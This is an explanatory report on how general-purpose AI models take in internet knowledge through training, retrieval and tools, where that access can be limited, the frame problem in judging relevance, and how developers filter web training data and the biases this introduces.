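# Should a general-purpose AI's access to internet knowledge be restricted, and how does it decide what information is important?

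## What does it mean for an AI to have access to internet knowledge?

General-purpose AI is software that can do many different tasks, such as answering questions, writing computer code or operating a web browser. Companies train systems like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on text from across the public web, and many of these products can also search the web while they answer. This report covers how such systems come to treat some information as more important than the rest, and whether anyone should limit what they have learned or can look up.

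"Access" to the internet can mean three things. A model may have learned something from the internet in training, so the knowledge is stored in the model. Software may fetch a web page when a user asks a question and give the model its text. Or the model may have live tools that let it open pages, fill in forms and place orders. Limiting one kind of access does not necessarily limit the other two.

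### How a model learns from text

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey guided by more than 100 experts, divides the development of an AI system into stages, beginning with data collection. Programs called crawlers visit web pages and copy their text, and developers then discard much of it. They filter for quality, removing text they judge repetitive, badly written or uninformative, and for safety, removing text related to dangerous subjects or behaviour.

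Next comes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A model at this point is an enormous set of numbers, the weights, with nothing useful in them yet. Software cuts the collected text into tokens (words or parts of words), and the model has to predict each token from the ones before it. The loss measures how badly it does:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(token | all earlier tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. If the text reads "acetone boils at 56 °C" and the model assigned "56" a probability of 0.02, that token adds 5.6 bits to the sum. At a probability of 0.9, it would add only 0.15 bits. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and it repeats this over trillions of tokens. According to Bengio and colleagues, the process takes weeks or months on tens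 or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Pretraining produces a model that can continue text but is not yet a useful assistant. Post-training shapes how it answers, including what it refuses. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then have people rate its attempts and adjust its weights to make highly rated answers more likely. Much of this is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. For instance, a hospital could fine-tune a general model on radiological images.

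The finished model is one component of the product that people use. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that adds a chat window, web access and other software. A model's context is the text available to it while it answers, including the user's question and any retrieved pages. Some developers keep the model's weights on their own computers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and train further.

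### Why a model is not a copy of the web

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records two descriptions, from a single hearing, of what AI models do with internet data, each partly right. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, said that the whole internet was "being compressed into a computer", while Ben Brooks, then head of public policy at the AI company Stability AI, said that the models "are not storing the data".

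A language model's weights are too small to hold a full copy of its training text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorised. They found that the models could store about 3.6 bits of information per weight. They also cite a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. If their figure holds at that size, which is an extrapolation from much smaller models, the weights can store about one bit per 520 tokens, too little to hold ordinary prose.

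Models both memorise ordinary text and learn general patterns from it. In experiments by Morris and colleagues, models memorised particular samples until they ran out of capacity, then increasingly learned reusable patterns instead. Memorisation and generalisation are hard to tell apart from a model's output. A model that prints all 31 digits of 2 to the power of 100 may have memorised them from a web page or calculated them. Morris and colleagues therefore count a text as memorised only to the extent that the model compresses it better than general knowledge of language and the world would allow.

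Brooks's account also needs correcting, because models do retain some passages word for word. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reported long memorised stretches of popular books, and in one case enough to rebuild a book from a short opening prompt. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models. One reproduced almost all of two books still in copyright, though most attempts recovered a tenth of a book or less. Ahmed and colleagues write that models memorise portions of their training data "but far from all". The legal status of those portions is unsettled. A German court held that memorised text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy, but the ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote.

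A model contains no searchable archive or index from which someone could delete an entry. This matters a great deal when someone wants to remove a piece of knowledge.

### One fact, three routes

Acetone, the solvent in many nail-varnish removers, boils at about 56 °C. Thousands of web pages give this figure, including data tables, encyclopaedia articles and homework forums.

An AI can access internet knowledge through its weights. OpenAI collects training data from the web with a crawler called GPTBot, and Anthropic uses one called ClaudeBot. During pretraining, every page on which "56" follows "acetone boils at" adjusts the weights to make that prediction slightly more likely, until the model can complete the sentence without retrieving a page.

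Once a figure is in an AI's training data, a site owner has almost no way to remove it. Owners can state their wishes in robots.txt, a file that lists which robots may visit which parts of a site. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey by the news industry's standards body, found that 41.3% of the sites surveyed blocked the robot of Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes a free archive of the web. But Anthropic describes a block on its robot, ClaudeBot, as a signal to exclude a site's "future materials", which leaves earlier crawls unaffected. OpenAI, in a 2024 position paper, called robots.txt an incomplete solution because other sites quote and repost material, and its creators have no say over those sites. A block by one site therefore doesn't keep out a fact as common as a boiling point.

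The developer has more options. It can filter out the pages and pretrain again, but Bengio and colleagues put the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. It can also try unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a model that already has it, but they judge the current methods fragile and liable to affect the model's other abilities.

Even if the removal works, a model may still be able to infer acetone's boiling point from related facts. Butanone, the next larger molecule in acetone's family, boils near 80 °C, and the one after it near 102 °C. A model that has learned those two figures and the trend can estimate acetone's boiling point to within a few degrees. Preventing this would require deleting the related facts too, which is harder than deleting the sentence that states the boiling point.

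Even the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded. Those people can also use fine-tuning to restore a fact that the developer removed.

An AI can access internet knowledge **through retrieval**, where the system runs a search when the user asks a question. It may use an index built in advance by a search robot, such as OpenAI's OAI-SearchBot or Anthropic's Claude-SearchBot, or it may fetch a page at that moment. The system adds the page's text to the context, and the model predicts its answer from text that includes "56 °C". The weights don't change, so a new conversation won't include the page unless the system fetches it again.

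Information is much easier to remove when the AI gets it through search. The site owner can take the page down or block the search crawler, and OpenAI says its search systems take about 24 hours to adjust to a change in robots.txt. The developer can also drop the page from its index.

OpenAI's documentation warns that robots.txt rules "may not apply" when its system fetches a page for a user, because the user initiated the visit. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that OpenAI removed an earlier assurance on December 9, 2025. Anthropic, by contrast, tells site owners that they can block Claude-User, its robot for user-requested visits. Both companies' statements are their own accounts of how their robots behave.

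Whoever does the blocking, a model that learned the boiling point in pretraining will still give it with search switched off.

**With live tools**, the model picks each next step itself. It writes a command, software runs it and adds the result to the context, and the model writes another. For example, it could open a chemical supplier's catalogue, compare two safety sheets, calculate the boiling point at the air pressure of a mountain laboratory, and order a bottle. Anthropic runs browsers that Claude uses to complete tasks like this, and documents them separately from its crawlers. In November 2026, Google published a guide for site owners who want to give Google-Agent access to their sites.

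The system's operator can take away a model's tools, and a website can block its browser, but neither undoes an order the model has already placed. Tool use is the only kind of access that lets a model change something outside its own conversation, so limiting it restricts the model's actions as well as its knowledge.

AI companies have begun to distinguish training from retrieval in their rules for publishers. On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced plans to honour a shared line in robots.txt that lets a site refuse AI training. Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* traces the line to a draft by Kevin Kelley of Anthropic, which has also begun to recognise the signal. The draft's vocabulary defines training as using content to change a generative model's learned parameters (its weights). Supplying a page to a model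 while it answers is called "grounding", and the companies treat it differently. Microsoft gives grounding a separate setting, while Google plans to read the shared line as a refusal of both training and grounding in its Gemini apps, unless the site gives Google's own control a different instruction. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* points out that the line covers how companies use content and does not keep robots off a site.

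### Where access can be limited

There are six points at which somebody can narrow what reaches a user.

- Collection: a block on crawlers can keep a site's future pages out of training, but it cannot reach copies on other sites or text that the developer already holds.
- Filtering: a developer can drop a whole subject from the training text before the model learns anything from it, but it cannot sort so much text without mistakes, and it does not touch what the model later finds by searching.
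- Training: unlearning can suppress a subject in the weights of an existing model, but it cannot yet do so dependably or without some risk to neighbouring knowledge.
- Post-training: a developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, but the knowledge behind the refusal stays in the weights, where a cleverly worded request or further training may bring it out.
- Checks on questions and answers: separate software can stop a harmful exchange on the developer's own service, but some attacks get past it, and it has no hold over an open-weight model on somebody else's computer.
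- Tools: withholding search, or confining the model to a sandbox (a closed computing environment), can cut off new pages and outside actions, but it removes nothing that the model has already learned.

The early limits are blunt and hard to reverse. If a developer filters out a subject before pretraining, the model lacks that knowledge for every user, whether a chemistry teacher or a poisoner. Checks and tools are added after the model has learned the material, so an operator can change them in an afternoon or set them differently for different customers, but an intruder who gets past them can still reach everything the model learned.

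### Selecting and restricting

Each of these limits requires somebody to decide what to restrict, and they can seldom decide from the text alone. Bengio and colleagues note that whether a piece of data is harmful depends on its context. They give the example of a user who asks about weaknesses in national strategies against biological threats. The answer would help a student or a civil defence planner, but it could also help an attacker. Similarly, acetone cleans glassware and removes nail varnish, but illicit drug laboratories also use it. A filter for dangerous chemistry has to either keep or remove a table of solvents, and removing it keeps it from students as well as drug makers.

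Even if a model's access is unrestricted, someone still has to choose what information it gets. A model that can store only one bit per 520 training tokens loses nearly all the detail of what it trains on. Developers have to decide which pages are worth the computing time, and a search service has to rank a few pages above millions of others. Judging what is important leaves information out even when nobody means to withhold it, so how a system ranks information has to be considered together with what to restrict.

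The two kinds of omission still differ in purpose and in how they go wrong. Developers who delete virology expect some people to miss it and accept that loss, whereas they expect nobody to miss a duplicate page. In practice the categories also overlap. Bengio and colleagues list the web's many languages and cultural bias in moderation among the things that make filtering harder, so a filter tuned on English chemistry may remove harmless pages in Swahili and let dangerous ones through.

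## Why is it hard for a machine to tell what is relevant?

Filtering, ranking and restricting information all require judging what matters, and AI researchers found early on that this judgement is hard to program. The difficulty first appeared as a technical problem in logic, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969. Philosophers later used the same name for the much broader question of how any thinker can use the few facts that are relevant to its situation without going through all the others.

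### The frame problem in logic

McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program to deduce the results of actions from facts about the world and rules for what each action does, which a programmer would write down. In one of their examples, a person looks up a phone number and then dials it. The proof failed because nothing in the rules implied that the person still had a telephone after opening the phone book.

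The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simpler case. A program has one rule that painting an object changes its colour and another that moving an object changes its position. Somebody paints a red object blue and then moves it into the garden. The program can deduce that the object is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object also changes its colour. The programmer has to add a "frame axiom" stating that moving an object doesn't change its colour, and another stating that painting an object doesn't change its position.

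The programmer must write an axiom for each fact that an action leaves unchanged. Since most actions leave most facts unchanged, M actions and N facts need almost M × N of these axioms. In a small world with 50 actions and 1,000 facts, if each action changes three facts, the programmer must write 50 × 997 = 49,850 of them.

Researchers wanted a single default rule that a fact stays as it is unless there is evidence that an action changed it. Classical logic can't express this rule because it is monotonic, meaning that extra premises never remove a conclusion. The rule has to allow for exceptions that nobody has thought of yet, such as moving an object into a pot of paint, which changes its color.

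Researchers therefore built non-monotonic logics, in which a program can withdraw a conclusion when it learns something new. Early versions allowed some odd conclusions. In the Yale shooting problem (1987), somebody loads a gun, waits, and fires at a victim. A logic that minimised the number of changes allowed the gun to unload itself during the wait and the victim to survive. Later versions fixed this. Raymond Reiter's solution uses one axiom per fact, which lists the actions that can change the fact and states that it otherwise stays the same. This cuts the 50,000 axioms to 1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved".

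These solutions assume a sensible list of facts. To illustrate the problem, the philosopher Jerry Fodor invented the property of being a "fridgeon", which every particle has when his fridge is on. Switching the fridge off then changes every particle in the universe. Any programmer would leave fridgeons off the list, but that is a judgement about relevance, and a human makes it before the machine starts reasoning.

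### Knowing what to ignore

The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the wider problem in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) with a story about three robots. The first, R1, needs its spare battery, which is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has that fact in its memory but does not infer that moving the wagon will also move the bomb.

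Its designers build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. When the bomb explodes, R1D1 has just proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The next model, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room, putting thousands of irrelevant implications on a list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

R2D1 fails because it has to examine each implication before dismissing it. Dennett concludes that designers need a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows". Adding rules about relevance to a deductive system doesn't achieve this. Dennett cites the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who pointed out that the system would still derive all the unwanted conclusions, plus annoying statements about their irrelevance.

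More knowledge doesn't help either. Dennett imagines giving R1D1 perfect probabilities for everything, such as 0.999996 that the room will contain no live elephants and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon when it moves. R1D1 would still have to find the one relevant number before the bomb went off.

Many AI programs updated only the facts that an action directly concerned, a shortcut the researcher Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. A robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard records only the cup's new location. This is fast and usually right, but if a spoon was resting in the cup, the robot now has the wrong location for the spoon.

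Fodor thought that no shortcut of this kind could be safe, because any belief may turn out to bear on any other. Whether to order acetone today could depend on a port strike, a change in customs law or the caretaker's holiday. Vision, by contrast, is largely unaffected by what a person knows. Someone who has measured the two lines in an optical illusion and found them equal still sees one as longer. Fodor argued that belief formation isn't isolated in this way, and that one can't say in advance which facts will matter. He took this to be a fundamental barrier to explaining thought as computation.

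Search engines rely on a person to decide which words are relevant. Once somebody types in "banana" and "mandolin", a search engine can find every page that mentions both in a fraction of a second, without reading billions of pages each time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the puzzle is how a system could work out that bananas and mandolins are relevant to its task in the first place.

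Another reply is that people overlook things too, so a machine only needs a good enough cut-off. Fodor answered that this leaves open where to put the cut-off, which was the original question. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw a regress in judging relevance. What is relevant depends on the context, but recognising the context means picking out its relevant features, which seems to require a wider context. Wheeler (2008) reports in *Cognition in Context* that Dreyfus partly blamed the assumption that intelligent behaviour works by consulting internal representations of the world.

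Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, disputes that this is one problem, calling the philosophers' objections "merely superficially related" to the problem in logic. He is right that they differ, since Reiter's axioms would not have saved R2D1. But the philosophers' wider problem matters more for a system with internet knowledge, because it gets worse as the number of facts grows.

### Importance depends on a goal

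Acetone's boiling point matters to a student distilling it and hardly at all to somebody removing nail varnish. Decision theory makes this precise with the value of information, which measures how much better a person can expect to do by learning something before choosing:

value of information = expected utility of the best choice with the information − expected utility of the best choice without it

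Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the person choosing. Suppose the probability of rain is 0.4. Carrying an umbrella has a utility of 6 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Without a forecast, the best expected utility the person can get is therefore 6, with either choice.

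With a perfect forecast, the person leaves the umbrella on dry days and carries it on wet ones, for an average value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4. The forecast is worth 8.4 − 6 = 2.4. By the same method, a forecast that is right 80% of the time in either weather is worth 1.44. Knowing the colour of the next bus is worth 0, because it is unrelated to the rain and so can't improve the choice.

These values depend on the person's situation, not on the information alone. If the person buys a good raincoat, so that leaving the umbrella behind is worth 10 in any weather, the forecast's value drops to 0. If only the red bus goes to their office, the colour matters a lot.

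The formula defines importance, but it doesn't make important information easy to find. Someone has to consider the bus to calculate that its colour is worth 0. A machine that ran the calculation for every fact in its memory would repeat R2D1's mistake, even if its calculations were better.

Some cognitive scientists think that living things work out what is relevant in a way no formula could. Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards (2012), in *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science*, argue that explaining the ability to focus on what matters, which they call relevance realisation, is a problem throughout the field. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, borrows their example of a chess game. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, the game has 30⁶⁰ sequences, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, which is more than the number of particles in the universe.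 No player could check them all, and ordinary life has far more options than chess.

On this account, an organism continually balances competing demands. *Rationality and relevance realization* describes one such trade-off, between efficiency and robustness. A bird that visits only the bushes where it found berries yesterday is efficient, but it goes hungry when those bushes are bare. Checking other bushes wastes time on most days but helps the bird cope on bad ones. The right balance depends on surroundings the bird doesn't yet know, so it can't fix the balance in advance and has to keep adjusting.

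Djedovic goes further in *Naturalizing relevance realization* and argues that cognition is not computational at all, because an algorithm starts from a well-defined problem, whereas an organism first has to turn a vague situation into one. Djedovic traces this ability to how organisms maintain themselves. The trade-off alone does not seem to support Djedovic's conclusion, since a program can also adjust its behaviour from feedback.

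### Have language models solved it?

Unlike Dennett's robots, language models don't rely on hand-written axioms or deduce every consequence of a plan before acting. Heylighen argues that they have sidestepped the frame problem. A model picks one word at a time, so a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 requires only about five million probabilities, which is easily manageable. The model never compares all 10,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, possible answers of that length.

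The probabilities are useful because people wrote the training text, and people mostly write about what they consider relevant. The model also has an attention mechanism, a learned way of giving some earlier words more weight than others. Heylighen therefore argues that the model acquires a sense of relevance along with its knowledge, but he doesn't test this. A likely continuation can still leave out the fact that matters. For example, R1's plan to pull out the wagon would have sounded reasonable.

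Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested this by asking models to act as a city guide. The prompt lists ten events in the city, including children playing in a square, an apartment building close to collapse, train delays and mimosa in bloom. A user wants to go to the library, and the model has to say which items affect the route and which it can ignore. The prompt then adds a path closure near the café and a train trip to a museum. The train delays, which hardly matter for the library trip, now matter a great deal.

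Oka gave the prompt, with no worked examples, to 13 models five times each. One of the 13 was a compressed version of another. Each answer could earn up to 60 points across six criteria. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The small open-weight models scored between 0 and 28. Oka concludes, with caveats, that some commercial models are beginning to give substantial answers to the problem.

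The scores are weak evidence for that. GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own, and no human checked the grades. The test used one scenario, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The bigger problem is that the prompt supplies ten candidate facts and includes a statement that some of them are irrelevant. Even R2D1 could sort ten facts by relevance in time. The hard part of the frame problem is finding those ten among millions, which Oka's test leaves out.

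A second study is closer to the original problem in logic. In *ProRAC*, Wu and Liu (2025) asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 what would be true after a series of actions, such as driving trucks between depots or stacking blocks. They used three existing benchmarks covering 14 small artificial worlds. They compared ordinary prompting with their own method, in which the model extracts the starting state, updates it in a separate step for each action, and answers from the final state.

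The method often helped a lot. On questions about the effects of actions in a world called Mystery, GPT-4o rose from 45.5% to 91.3% and DeepSeek-V3 from 52.2% to 100%. But it frequently made results worse with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. It also did poorly in Visitall, a navigation world whose description lists every connection between locations. On one Visitall task, GPT-4o fell from 80% to 53%. Wu and Liu suspect the long description made it hard for the models to extract the state they needed.

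Their review of the wrong answers is more informative than the scores. Sometimes the models changed the state of objects the action did not affect, which is the mistake that frame axioms exist to prevent. At other times the models missed indirect effects. For example, when an action moved one block off another and onto the table, a model would record that the moved block had nothing on top of it but miss that the block underneath was now clear too.

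This study is also limited because it tested old models in toy worlds. Wu and Liu found labelling errors in one benchmark and could correct only the ones they noticed. Their method requires the model to write out the state of every object after every action. This is practical with a few dozen objects, but Fodor and Dennett said a machine with broad knowledge could never manage such exhaustive updating.

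Someone who thinks learned statistics only hide the frame problem can point to these errors. On this view, people have already done most of the selecting, because writers chose what to write down and users choose what to put in the prompt. The model then does well in situations that resemble the ones people have described. In 1984, Dennett raised a similar objection to programs that relied on stereotyped scripts for everyday events. They worked until something happened that wasn't in the script, and then they couldn't recover. Part of his objection doesn't apply to language models, because they learn their patterns, whereas programmers had to write and repair the scripts.

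The evidence fits neither view completely. Language models avoid R2D1's paralysis, since they answer promptly without working through everything they have learned. But they still make R1's mistake. Missing the block is the same kind of error R1 made with the bomb on the wagon. This failure is harder to notice than paralysis, because an answer that overlooks something can read as well as one that doesn't. People overlook spoons in cups too, and neither study gave its tasks to human volunteers, so the studies can't show whether models make this mistake more often than people do.

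## Who decides which web pages a model is trained on?

Writers, users and developers all help select the information a language model uses. Developers do this by choosing the text it trains on. Nobody could read that much text, so engineers write rules, collect examples of good writing and pick the tests they want the model to do well on. Software then applies those choices to billions of pages.

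Few companies publish the details of their training data. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) noted in *DataComp-LM* that even developers who release a model's weights describe the data only in broad terms, if at all. One exception is the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that released both the weights and the training text for the family of models described in *Olmo 3* (2025).

### From a crawl to a training set

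The *Olmo 3* team started with 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, a free web archive, up to December 2024. The snapshots held 252.6 billion documents, not counting pages whose publishers had blocked the archive's crawler.

A web page's code includes menus, buttons and cookie notices, so a program has to extract the prose. This step has a surprisingly large effect on the trained model. Li and colleagues trained otherwise identical models on text from three extraction programs and scored them on 22 standard tests, where 0 means random guessing and 100 is perfect. The model trained on Common Crawl's ready-made text scored 20.7, while those trained on text from two stricter programs scored 24.1 and 24.5.

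Next, the Olmo team applied rules of thumb. Software dropped addresses on a list of spam and pornography sites, as well as documents that were too short, too long, too repetitive, or had too many symbols. The team kept only documents that a small program classified as English. These steps removed 84.6% of the documents and left 38.8 billion.

Such rules take little computation but are crude. One common rule requires a page to contain at least two of eight ordinary English words, such as "the" and "with", so a bare table of solvents and their boiling points could fail it.

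Most of the remaining documents were copies. Removing exact duplicates cut the count to 12.8 billion, and removing near-duplicates, such as the same article under different headers, cut it to 9.8 billion. Finally, the team removed long passages that recurred across documents, keeping at least one copy of each, which left 9.7 billion documents. Removing copies also discarded some information about quality, because earlier research had found that pages with many copies tend to be slightly better.

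About 38 of every 1,000 documents in the crawl remained at this point. Many of the other 962 were copies, so the share of information lost was smaller than the share of documents removed.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested two well-known filtering recipes on a random sample of Common Crawl. The RefinedWeb rules, which resemble Olmo's, kept 13% of the tokens. DCLM-Baseline, developed by Li and colleagues, also removes duplicates and applies a quality classifier, and it kept 2.1%. Because a small sample contains few duplicates, most of the second drop probably comes from the classifier.

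### How a classifier scores a page

A quality classifier is a small program that has learned to tell two piles of text apart. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. A developer chooses good examples for one pile and takes the other at random from the web. Software turns each document into a list of numbers that summarises its content, and a simple statistical method finds the combination of those numbers that best separates the piles. The classifier then estimates the probability that a new page came from the good pile. The developer ranks every page by this score and keeps the top fraction.

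For an ideal classifier trained on piles of equal size, the score is:

score = p(page | good pile) / [p(page | good pile) + p(page | web)]

A page's score depends as much on how rare its kind is on the web as on how common it is in the good pile. Suppose one kind of page makes up 4% of the good pile and 4% of the web. It scores 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.04) = 0.5. A rarer kind makes up 1% of the good pile but only 0.1% of the web, so it scores 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001), or about 0.91. The rarer kind scores higher even though the good pile contains four times as much of the other.

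Nait Saada and colleagues found this effect in trained models. As they filtered more strictly, their models generally scored better on a test of school science. But the models often got worse at predicting the good examples, and with two sets of examples they did worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. The classifier seems to help mainly by removing bad text.

The choice of good examples matters a lot. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Li and colleagues compared several sets of examples while holding everything else fixed. An imitation of OpenAI's mixture scored 37.5 and Wikipedia alone scored 35.7. The best set scored 41.0 and combined a collection of instructions and answers with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. *Olmo 3* uses both and adds conversations between people and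 chatbots. As a result, pages now score well if they resemble helpful answers rather than encyclopaedia or newspaper articles.

The researchers also set the threshold, using test results. Li and colleagues kept the top 10% of pages because that gave a score of 41.0, compared with 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%. Nobody had judged the other 90% to be bad. They also found that people's ratings of text were of limited use for choosing training data. When they kept the pages with the strongest links from other pages, a measure of popularity that search engines made famous, the model did worse than with no such filter.

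### How much of each source

After scoring the pages, a developer decides how often each kind of text will appear in training. The *Olmo 3* team sorted its web pages into 24 topics and split each topic into 20 bands by quality score. To choose the proportions of topics and sources, they trained many tiny models on different blends and tested each one. They then used a statistical model to predict how other blends would score and searched for the one with the best predicted average. They avoided repeating any source more than about four to seven times.

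| Source | Share of available tokens | Share of training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% |
| Computer code | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Scientific papers with their formulas intact | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% |

Code increased the most, with repetition bringing it to about three times as many tokens in the final mix as in the source. Only 3.15 billion general web documents, about 1.2% of those in the original crawl, contributed anything to the final mix.

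Wikipedia's share is tiny even though many people trust it, and adding it and other selected sources to web text doesn't always improve a model. Li and colleagues tested an older recipe in which a third of the text came from Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and a question-and-answer site. Adding these sources improved models trained on poorly filtered web text, raising one model's score from 23.7 to 25.9. When they added them to their own filtered web text, the score fell from 31.1 to 29.9.

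All these decisions depend on the tests, so a team that picks its target tests is also choosing subjects, even if it regards the tests as neutral measurements. The Olmo team chose its tests to give priority to science, medical and laboratory knowledge, mathematics and code, so its search favoured text that helps with those subjects. *Organize the Web* (2025) describes experiments that adjusted the balance of topics to suit two popular tests, one of them made of exam questions. The new balance raised the score on a separate set of hard science questions from 34.0 to 40.6, but it lowered the score on a test of social reasoning from 49.9 to 47.8.

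Developers sometimes state their reasons for excluding a document, which a quality score doesn't show. When the Olmo team found personal details in academic PDFs, it asked whether that type of document was meant for the public. By that test, it could keep a conference paper that named its authors' employers but had to remove a bank statement with the same details.

### Whose writing gets through

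Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the GPT-3 classifier from OpenAI's description, ran it on 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers, and matched each school to census data. Newspapers from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each effect was small. Doubling local home values was associated with a rise of about one percentage point in the score, and all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

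Subject and style had larger effects. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points above pieces about food, and writing in the first or second person lowered the score by 5 points. The scores also matched other ideas of quality poorly. Articles from unreliable news sites scored about as well as articles from reliable ones, and Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction. Gururangan and colleagues argue that any definition of high-quality text is a value judgement, and that no corpus is truly general-purpose.

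That classifier is no longer used, but newer filters also favor some kinds of writing over others. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 training sets for African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. A detection program found it in about 0.18% of documents in a lightly filtered set and in 0.0009% of documents in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages. They also tested 16 filters on web text, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than mainstream white English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a model of good writing, so formal examples don't always produce the expected bias.

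The detection program is unreliable. When native speakers checked a sample, they found features of African American Language in fewer than half of the documents, which suggests that the true shares are even lower. They also judged that about half of the passages with those features were probably not written by native speakers, including some company posts on social media. Loosening the filters would therefore bring back caricatures as well as real speech.

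Filters against offensive text have a similar side effect. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and tested the filters those reports described. The filters reduced harmful content, but they also left groups that face discrimination less represented in the data.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) examined four such filters in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. One removes any text containing a word from a list of sexual terms, whatever the context. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, it caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people (people who are not transgender). Another filter, a list of slurs, caught a slightly higher share of the sentences mentioning cisgender people. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the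 ones that a filter flagged. The filters appear to discard a lot of harmless text along with the abuse, although two readers can't settle what belongs in a training set, and the sample deliberately included many cases on which the automated systems disagreed.

A training pipeline can drop whole languages and dialects before assessing the quality of their pages, at the step where software guesses each page's language. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that this software is unreliable for minority dialects and for languages with little text online.

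Even when a language gets through filtering, the remaining text can lack some subjects. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) found that a filtered Romanian corpus had too little science, mathematics and technology, and too much finance and food, compared with its English counterpart. Yet a model trained on the filtered text outperformed one trained on unfiltered text. A Romanian developer who cares about test results would therefore reasonably filter the text and add scientific material from other sources.

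A developer can also choose sources by hand. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), a collection built mainly for Dutch, avoids Reddit and Common Crawl because of the offensive and outdated opinions they contain, and relies mostly on sources that already have editors or moderators. People can inspect and dispute a list of sources, but this approach leaves much of the decision to those editors and moderators, who have preferences of their own.

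### Does a very large model need the filter?

The usual case for filtering is that it produces better models. Mohri and colleagues asked whether this remains true when computing power is no obstacle. Most comparisons fix the amount of computing, which favours clean text, because time spent on junk is time taken from something better. They looked instead for the lowest loss that each dataset could produce with any size of model and any length of training:

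best loss(D) = minimum over M and N of loss(D, M, N)

D is the dataset, M the number of weights, and N the number of training steps. Their models had 15 million to 7 billion weights, and their pools (random samples of Common Crawl) had about 670 million to 10 billion tokens. They measured loss on three sets of cleaner text, two of them educational.

On the smallest pool, the researchers compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions. One filter kept only English (28.2% of tokens), one removed repetitive documents (keeping 45.3%), and one applied the rule about common words (keeping 50.4%). The other two were the full RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline recipes. For the model with 15 million weights, the unfiltered pool seemed unlikely ever to match the loss of most filtered versions. For models with 330 million weights or more, it produced a lower loss than all five after enough passes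 through the data. The lowest loss, about 4.9 bits per token, came from a model with 1 billion weights trained on the unfiltered pool.

The strictest filter, DCLM-Baseline, may be at a disadvantage in this test because it leaves only about 14 million of 670 million tokens, which is very little for a large model to learn from. Mohri and colleagues reran the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, and the unfiltered pool still performed better. They also note that this scarcity is an effect of strict filtering itself, since the filtered set will always be far smaller than its source.

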